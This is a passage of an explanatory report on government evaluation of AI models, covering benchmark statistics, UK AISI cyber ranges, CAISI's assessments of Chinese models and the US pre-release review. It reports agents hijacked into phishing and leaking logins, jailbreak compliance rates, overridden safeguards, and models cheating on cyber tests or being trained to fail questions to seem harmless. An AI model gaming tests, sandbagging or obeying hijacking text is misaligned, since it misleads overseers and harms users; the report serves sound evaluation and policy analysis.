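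These accounts come mainly from the companies and the institutes, which have good reason to publicise their successes. They do show two different kinds of repair. A software flaw may have a definite fix that an engineer can check in an afternoon. Testers have to attack a changed filter again, because it may block the reported jailbreak but miss a slight variation. UK AISI did this with OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. Its testers sent more than a dozen reports, OpenAI made changes, and the testers attacked those changes. The U.S. AI Safety Institute likewise suggests that developers who add safeguards consider another round of red-teaming before release.

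Nothing in either country's arrangements obliges a developer to make the repair or wait for the retest.

### From test results to a score

The reports also contain scores, which small choices by the evaluators can change greatly. NIST's guidelines on this, AI 800-2, cover automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and marks the results. CAISI published an initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into choosing what to measure, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

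Evaluators should first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the answer. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) singles out internet access as an especially important decision. A model that can search the web during a test may find the answers there. Removing access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because a hacker would have internet access. Computing power also matters, because a model often scores higher if it can reason for longer. A comparison is unfair when one model gets ten times as much computing power as another.

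Evaluators also have to decide how hard to try to make the model perform well. A capable model may look weak when given a plain prompt, because it misunderstands the task or refuses it. Evaluators can reword the prompt, supply better tools or train the model further, which they call elicitation. This is usually right when they are testing for a dangerous ability, since a determined attacker would do the same. But if they keep adjusting their prompts until the model passes 50 particular tasks, the final score will partly reflect their knowledge of those tasks. They can avoid this by adjusting the prompts on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another.

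Even in a well-run test, a model's score depends partly on which tasks are included. Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 hacking tasks, a score of 60%. If the tasks are a random sample of all the hacking tasks of interest, the standard error is the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of tasks. When each result is a pass (1) or a fail (0), the standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Dividing by √50 gives 0.069, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points. The model's success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

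A rival model that completed 35 of the same 50 tasks would score 70%, but the evaluators couldn't be confident that it was better at hacking. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. With DualChem's 600 questions, the margin around a score of 67% would be only about 4 points, again assuming a random sample. In practice, evaluators rarely have a random sample, because they use whatever tasks people have managed to write. If ten of the 50 tasks involve nearly the same software flaw, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

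### Accuracy on these tasks and on similar ones

The 14-point margin applies to the model's performance on hacking tasks in general. Estimating its performance on these 50 tasks alone requires a different calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), a February 2026 paper from CAISI and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider population of similar questions.

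A model that passes the same 30 of 50 tasks every time and always fails the other 20 has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 60%, with no margin of error. Its generalized accuracy still has a margin of 14 points, because it might have scored higher or lower on a different 50 tasks, and rerunning the same tasks won't reduce that margin. If a model instead has a 60% chance of passing any task, running each of the 50 tasks ten times would cut the margin on both measures to about 4 points.

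An attacker would notice the difference as well. The consistent model will never complete the 20 tasks it fails, however often the attacker asks, while the erratic one has a 94% chance of completing any given task within three independent attempts. A single score of 60% doesn't show this, so a useful report gives the results of repeated runs on each task.

For a closer analysis, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which have long been used in other fields. These models estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty together. In a simple version, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty, where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three public benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to the usual average and had narrower margins of error, but the method requires more assumptions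 about the data.

It also revealed differences that the average scores hid. The models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether an argument was logically valid. But a model tended to get a particular table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while it was more likely to change its answer to the same logic question from one run to the next. UK AISI's researchers have developed related methods for expensive tests of agents, some of which produce fewer than 20 results. These methods make good use of a small sample, but they can't make it as informative as a much larger one.

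### Shared tests and tools

Two laboratories that write their own testing software can get different scores from the same model without knowing why. UK AISI tries to prevent this with Inspect, a free program it released in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that sets out how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver gives the model its tools and the scorer checks whether the model has found the hidden text. The model can run commands in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment meant to protect other computers.

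Outsiders can read the code, so they can repeat a test and see which settings the evaluators chose. The drawback of publishing a test is that developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the test's questions and answers.

By contrast, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a platform NIST opened in July 2026, grades models on data that NIST keeps private, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. The programme is voluntary and starts with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but outsiders have to trust NIST that the questions are good. Secrecy may be unavoidable for dangerous subjects, since a public list of the best questions about nerve agents would be useful to someone planning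 an attack.

Organisations that want to design a test for their own purposes can use the four-stage method in another NIST draft, AI 200-2. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced the comment period, which ran until October 2026. The bank from the earlier sections would probably find this method more useful than a frontier model's chemistry score.

The institutes also share methods through an international network that nine countries and the European Union formed in November 2024. Its members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, but not China. Like the British and American institutes, it has dropped "safety" from its name, and it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and adds advice for independent evaluators. The recommendations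 include checking automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers, because a second language model often does the marking and can be wrong or biased. They also include avoiding "saturated" tests, on which the leading models all score too highly for the results to separate them.

The guide leaves out attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and most of the problems specific to testing agents. These are the areas of testing that matter most for security, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science may cover them later. For now, its members share a written method mainly for the testing that is easiest to standardise.

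### Who decides on access

A developer that has signed an agreement still controls most of the test. It can choose which version to hand over, how much to explain about it and how much time to allow before release. Google told *Time* magazine in 2025 that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, although Google had signed international commitments on testing. Testing after release can still lead to repairs, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, but attackers can use the model until those repairs are made. A developer that has already published the model's weights can't take them back.

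Short notice also weakens the result. Testers who get a week can run automated tests and some quick attacks, but not an uplift study that takes months. They may also receive an unfinished version of the model, and if the developer keeps training it, the report won't describe the version people use.

The case for a voluntary system is that testers learn more from a company that wants to help them. A law could require a company to provide a copy of its model by a certain date, but it would be much harder to write one that covered every prototype, filter score and conversation with an engineer that Anthropic and OpenAI provided. A company that feared a penalty might also have its lawyers approve each answer. OpenAI's quick repair suggests that it found CAISI's report useful.

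But testers who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to protect it. An institute that embarrasses a company over one model may get later or more limited access to the next. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, that risk could affect which tests the institute proposes or how plainly it words a summary. Outsiders would struggle to tell, because they see only what the institutes and companies choose to publish.

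Legal powers can also coexist with cooperation. Bank supervisors can demand documents by law, yet they learn a good deal from informal talks with the banks. A government could require a minimum, such as access to a version with reduced safeguards a fixed number of weeks before release, and leave deeper access to voluntary agreement. Companies that already cooperate might notice little change except to their release dates. The requirement would matter most for a developer that refuses testing, since the trust the institutes have built with OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't give them access to that developer's models.

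## Reading a published government evaluation

Most people learn of a government evaluation from a headline. The headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) is accurate, but it omits that five hours was the fastest of the model's 12 runs and that UK AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards. To judge such a result, a reader needs to know what the evaluators wanted to find out, which models they compared and under what conditions.

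### How UK AISI builds and scores a cyber range

The Last Ones, a range built by UK AISI, simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four separate sections. Its designers planted a chain of weaknesses for the model to find. The full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the whole network. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

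The model starts with access to the network and works alone. Evaluators count the steps it completes before it uses 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They usually repeat the run ten times and report the average. The average is useful for comparing models that never finish, but it can mislead. A model that always stops at step 16 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and completes no steps in the others, but only the second could take over the network.

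The token limit affects the score too. UK AISI found that raising such limits changes how capable models appear and how fast the field seems to be advancing. A model that fails within the limit might succeed for an attacker who pays for more tokens.

Some successes are also misleading. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. For example, a model might find the answer in a file the evaluators left behind, which would prove little about its ability to hack. So it's worth checking whether the evaluators read the record of what the model did or only counted its successes.

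### The first completed attack

In April 2026 UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But the three successes prove that the model could complete the attack, which may matter more, because an attacker who fails can often try again.

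The range had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for actions that would normally set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The model failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial controls.

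A month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

### A harder network with no planted route

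UK AISI expected ranges without defences to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, so it spent five months developing a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The range's designers did not plant a route in, because they wanted to know whether a model could find one by itself in a network that followed good defensive practice.

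The models began on a computer with access to the network but had no login for it. Their goal was to recover the password hash of the chief administrator's account in the research section. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows networks an attacker can often use it in place of the password. Zorz (2026) noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models received only this goal.

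UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers three models, all from OpenAI:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. UK AISI noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

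Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. For a defender, it's more worrying than the speed, because a company can fix every weakness it knows about and still have others nobody has found.

Some coverage compared the five months it took to build the range with the five hours it took to solve it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares setting a test with passing it. Nobody has published the time a human team would need to solve the range.

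### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

Twelve successes out of 12 suggest a true success rate of at least 74% on this network, under these conditions. Chance is less of a concern than whether the conditions were close enough to those of a real attack.

UK AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results better indicate what someone who stole the weights could do than what an ordinary customer could do. The version of GPT-6.2 Astra it tested was also a pre-release one. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it later launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access.

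The network also had no security team to notice an intruder during a run that typically lasted 15 hours, only automatic protection software. The test therefore doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on the company's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. If those tasks are a fair guide, the newer model was much better at breaking in but no better at hiding.

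A mistake in a router's settings also gave the models a head start. They could forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, which let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. In effect, they started with a foothold inside the network. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test starting with a foothold and starting from outside separately.

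Other conditions could also matter. UK AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

UK AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level on the company's scale. One criterion for that rating is whether a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. The setup error weakens the evidence about the start of the attack. "Hardened" also has no fixed meaning. In September, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, although the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run.

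UK AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could all help an attacker do more. Even with these limits, the bank's security team could reasonably conclude that an intruder with a foothold and an unrestricted model of this kind might take over a small, well-built network within a day for less than $200, if nobody was monitoring it. It would make sense for the bank to check who monitors its network at night.

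### DeepSeek's security in 2025

CAISI's published evaluations have mostly compared Chinese models with American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks to see how they differ in performance, cost, security and adoption.

The best American model solved over 20% more cyber and software engineering tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The differences in security were much larger. Agents using R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious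 requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking result would matter to the bank if it were thinking of building an agent on a DeepSeek model. But "12 times" could mean 12% against 1%, or 60% against 5%, so the bank would also need the underlying rates. The jailbreaking figures include both rates, but they come from only one technique. The American institute's own hijacking tests, described in the section on agents, showed how much a better attack can raise the success rate, so 8% isn't an upper limit for the American models. None of these figures automatically applies to DeepSeek's later models.

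### One model, four estimates of the gap

In May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. This one was about capability and cost, and CAISI gave no jailbreaking or hijacking rates. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. Other evaluators, including DeepSeek itself, reached different figures:

| Evaluator | What it measured | Closest comparison | Gap |
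|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | Separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in five subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

These estimates could all be correct. DeepSeek was free to choose benchmarks that suited its model, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and used some questions that weren't public. CAISI also checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's score on a public science test, to rule out a mistake in its own setup. This makes CAISI's estimate of general ability more convincing than DeepSeek's.

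The overall score is a poor measure of hacking ability because CAISI gave cyber only a fifth of the weight. The other subjects were software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the cyber benchmark, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. According to a footnote, CAISI estimated the 32% from the model's results on only some of the challenges.

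In CAISI's overall scores, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, and that 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 93%. Both would nearly always solve very easy tasks, which is why their scores on some of the mathematics tests were only a few points apart.

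### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

UK AISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro come from a July 2026 study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On separate cyber tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the ranges it matched those released almost seven months earlier. In 2025 UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

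UK AISI treats the four-to-seven-month gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare. Defenders can use the best closed models to find weaknesses before anyone can download a model of similar ability. The lower price of running open-weight models may shorten that time in practice. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap isn't a forecast, and UK AISI warned that future open-weight models might not match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

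The safeguards of these open-weight models barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers asked again.

The same month, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the latest leading models. On ExploitBench, which measures progress towards attacking a software flaw, Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The test used 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The American models gained the most dangerous kind of control, the ability to run any code, in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 gained it in none.

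In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 got about halfway on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that this result doesn't show how reliably the model could attack real companies.

The institutes had disabled the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is fair as a measure of ability, but a criminal has to choose among the models that are available. A model that is "behind" isn't necessarily less dangerous, because a weaker model that complies may be more useful to him than a stronger one that refuses.

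The joint evaluation covered the harm Kimi K3 could do to others, so it is of little help to a company that wants to know how easily an agent built on the model can be hijacked. In the studies described in the section on agents, the results on hijacking differed greatly depending on whether the attacker could adapt.

### Security findings and trade competition

CAISI's mandate includes both testing for security flaws and assessing how the United States compares with foreign competitors. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek included hijacking figures alongside findings on price, the spread of Chinese models and how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". He also presented the Kimi K3 results as proof of an American lead.

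Covering price and security weaknesses in the same evaluation is practical, since anyone choosing a model wants to know both. But a commercial argument can make a sound security finding easier to dismiss. A buyer outside the United States might reasonably wonder whether a department that promotes American business would publish results that reflected badly on it.

Some of the evidence counts against simple bias. CAISI reported in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote American companies, also found the Chinese models behind, so the capability gap is hard to dismiss as promotion, even if its size is uncertain. The British study does not provide a similar check on the 2025 jailbreaking and hijacking rates. A buyer who doubts those rates can run the public version of the AgentDojo test on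 the model it plans to use.

### The halt in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the account, which rests on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that people could misuse advanced models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally.

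CAISI nevertheless published three more model assessments, according to NIST's publications page. They cover three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, which came out a week after the reported halt; Kimi K3; and GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The other later items on the page are guidance documents. Either the halt exempted Chinese models or officials soon lifted it for them.

The halt changed less than it might seem, because CAISI was already publishing mainly on Chinese models. On the page, the most recent assessment devoted to an American model is a joint test with UK AISI from 2024, though later work includes American models as comparisons. UK AISI published separate results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the two Astra models during 2026. An American company that wants a detailed government assessment of how well an American model can hack therefore has to rely mainly on UK AISI.

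Two members of Congress objected to the halt, for partly different reasons. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

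Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August, after assessments of Chinese models had begun to appear again, to ask why officials had blocked CAISI's reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, since it had reportedly stopped publishing such findings. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish the results where appropriate. Neither letter included a request that CAISI keep security separate from competition with China, and Khanna's would probably bring the two closer together.

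### What an evaluator can keep secret

Evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of an evaluation secret. Secrecy keeps test answers out of training data and dangerous details away from criminals. It also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail particular questions so that it seems harmless, and it can protect any intelligence about weapons or foreign hackers that went into a test.

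These reasons apply mainly to the questions, the attack methods and the intelligence. They are much weaker for what a test covers, the token limit, the model's starting access, the state of its safeguards, or the score that has consequences for the developer. A company needs this information to test its own model beforehand and to judge whether the government's result is fair. A developer that knows the threshold might aim to finish just below it, but governments post speed limits even though drivers do the same.

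UK AISI disclosed the router error in Zero Energy, so anyone can take it into account when judging the result. If evaluators made a similar mistake in a classified test and the result delayed a model's release, the developer might never find out that it had grounds to object.

A government could also give the developer the details in confidence. This would protect most of the secrets and let the company check for errors, but customers and rival researchers would still have to take the result on trust. Budd's letter pointed out that, under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director decides when it is appropriate to share the government's classified assessments with developers.

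## Going through the US government's pre-release review

The classified assessments in Budd's letter are part of a review that section 3 of Executive Order 14409 created for the most capable American models. The review is separate from CAISI's testing agreements, and participation is voluntary. But within a month of the order, the Trump administration had made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back the launch of another, so the order's text alone doesn't show how free a developer is to decline.

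### The steps in section 3

The White House gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to design the review, which has five steps:

1. Officials build a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures AI models' advanced cyber abilities.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on is covered.
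4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The two sides agree terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, an electricity company could use it to find and fix flaws in its own software before criminals have a model that can find them too. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming before public release instead.

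| Task | Who leads or decides | Whom they consult |
|---|---|---|
| Design the benchmark and the framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The national cyber director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Set the threshold for a covered model | The NSA's director | The national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other defence officials |
| Choose trusted partners | The developer and the government | Nobody named |

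NIST has input into the design but no guaranteed role in setting the threshold, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The NSA is an obvious choice to judge hacking ability, since breaking into foreign networks is part of its work. But the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider to catch errors.

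The benchmark covers only cyber abilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent but was poor at hacking would score below the threshold, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

### Two launches in June 2026

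In April Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. On 9 June it released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with added safeguards, to the public, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer. Reports soon followed that people could override the safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

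Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so the ban covered foreign employees of American companies. It also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes. Anthropic had no easy way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explained to its clients.

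On 26 June the government let Anthropic bring back Mythos 5 for a restricted group of users. Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter four days later, and the models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order to Anthropic.

Also on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. It had planned to open the model to everyone. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not think this kind of process should become the "long-term default". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the general launch, which followed the next day.

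Neither case went through the framework, which officials were still writing. The government didn't issue an export order against OpenAI, but the company received its request while Anthropic's models were off the market, and it could see what the government was able to do.

### What outsiders know about the framework

The White House said officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. On 4 August they went over it with staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. They did not plan to publish it, which a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Only companies in the process would get the details. The order doesn't require publication, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

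The public knows about the framework's contents mainly through unnamed people who had heard about the White House meetings. Based on their accounts, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of everyone who did. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they would release.

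The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nobody can recall an open model, so the exclusion is hard to defend on security grounds and may have more to do with competition. A Brookings researcher told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, officials told companies they were considering whether to extend the review to open-weight models.

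The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued. In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms that companies had received for a related clearinghouse on software flaws, the documents that name the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangement. On 30 October the government refused to release any of this material. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official index of the withheld material, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, including a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July.

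The government cited three exemptions to withhold the framework, which protect classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged or internal deliberations. Some passages may well qualify. But officials had already gone through the document with several competing companies, so it's harder to believe that they can't release a single sentence.

Some confusion remained among participants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that, a month after the briefing, industry sources still didn't know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models counted. One source summed up the official definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean".

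### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that it is, in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank leans left and is hostile to Trump. Conner made the same charge in the legal publication Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so the two articles are one voice. The argument goes like this:

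1. Under a licensing system, a company needs the government's permission to release a product.
2. The government has shown that it will take a frontier model off the market when it objects to the release.
3. Developers have noticed, and OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 until officials approved a wider launch.
4. The government also sets the standard for these models and influences who gets them early.
5. A developer therefore needs permission in practice, whatever the order says.

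The government has already forced a withdrawal, which shows that it can. The evidence that developers now need permission is weaker. It consists mainly of one OpenAI launch that was delayed by 13 days, and nobody knows what would have happened if the company had refused. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, but that alone doesn't show that Google was waiting for approval.

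Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose which partners got early access to their most capable cyber models. They now need the government's approval for those choices, two people told CNBC, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House replied that participation was voluntary.

The June action might also have had a narrower cause, Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports a suspicion that the export controls were part of that dispute. If so, they are weaker evidence of a general system, but developers would still have reason to worry, because a company's political standing could matter more than its test results.

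Some people who want much less regulation than Conner agree with his description. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch, calls the arrangement a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements. An ordinary licence at least has conditions that an applicant can read and meet.

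*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that people will suspect favouritism whether a model passes or fails, because they can't check the reasons. The James Madison Institute had warned in May, before the order, that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions. These might concern safety at first and later what a model is allowed to say.

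The critics disagree about the remedy. AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* favours standards that grow out of industry practice. It calls this approach slower and messier than licensing, but predicts that such standards will adapt as the technology changes and protect large firms less. Conner wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president can make such decisions alone and in secret.

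### The administration's answer

The administration replies that participation is voluntary, and the text of the order supports this. A developer that ignores the framework breaks no rule in it. Just Security further argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme, because the order invokes no statute that would allow one.

Read literally, the disclaimer doesn't conflict with the export controls, though Conner calls them a stark contradiction of it. The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department acted under separate export powers. Under section 5, the order leaves those powers untouched and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company could therefore submit its model, wait 30 days, hear no objection and still receive an export order three days after launch. It might win in court, but by then a rival could have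 released a better model.

The argument for secrecy is that attackers and foreign developers would learn from a published test what American agencies can do and what worries them. Londoño and De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, both accept that some details should stay classified. De Mooy responds that export controls have long combined public thresholds with secret methods. Companies could look up the encryption key length or processor speed at which the rules applied, while the government kept its methods for assessing the technology classified.

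AI has no equally convenient number. Earlier American rules used 10²⁶ computing operations in training, which a developer can calculate in advance. But better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computing, and further training can add dangerous skills with little extra computing. De Mooy would therefore use such a figure only to decide which models need a closer look. The NSA could also describe an ability in words, for instance by announcing that it reviews any model able to take over a small company network unaided, while keeping its own test network secret. Developers would then know whether to expect a review, and the announcement would reveal very little to foreign spies.

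### Preparing for a threshold nobody has published

A developer can start by asking the government about a model that is still under development, which the order allows. A company with a CAISI agreement already has a government contact, even if the NSA makes the decision. The developer should ask in writing and keep the answer, since the framework's terms may change without public notice.

A developer can also estimate where its model stands by comparing it with models that have already alarmed officials. If a new closed model matches Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 on public hacking tests, its developer should plan for a review. This comparison will become outdated, though. If "state-of-the-art" means the best models of the moment, the threshold will rise with each release, and a model that would have counted in August may not count in December. If it means a fixed level of ability, more and more models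 will cross the threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* includes the view that defining this term is the hardest part of the order to carry out.

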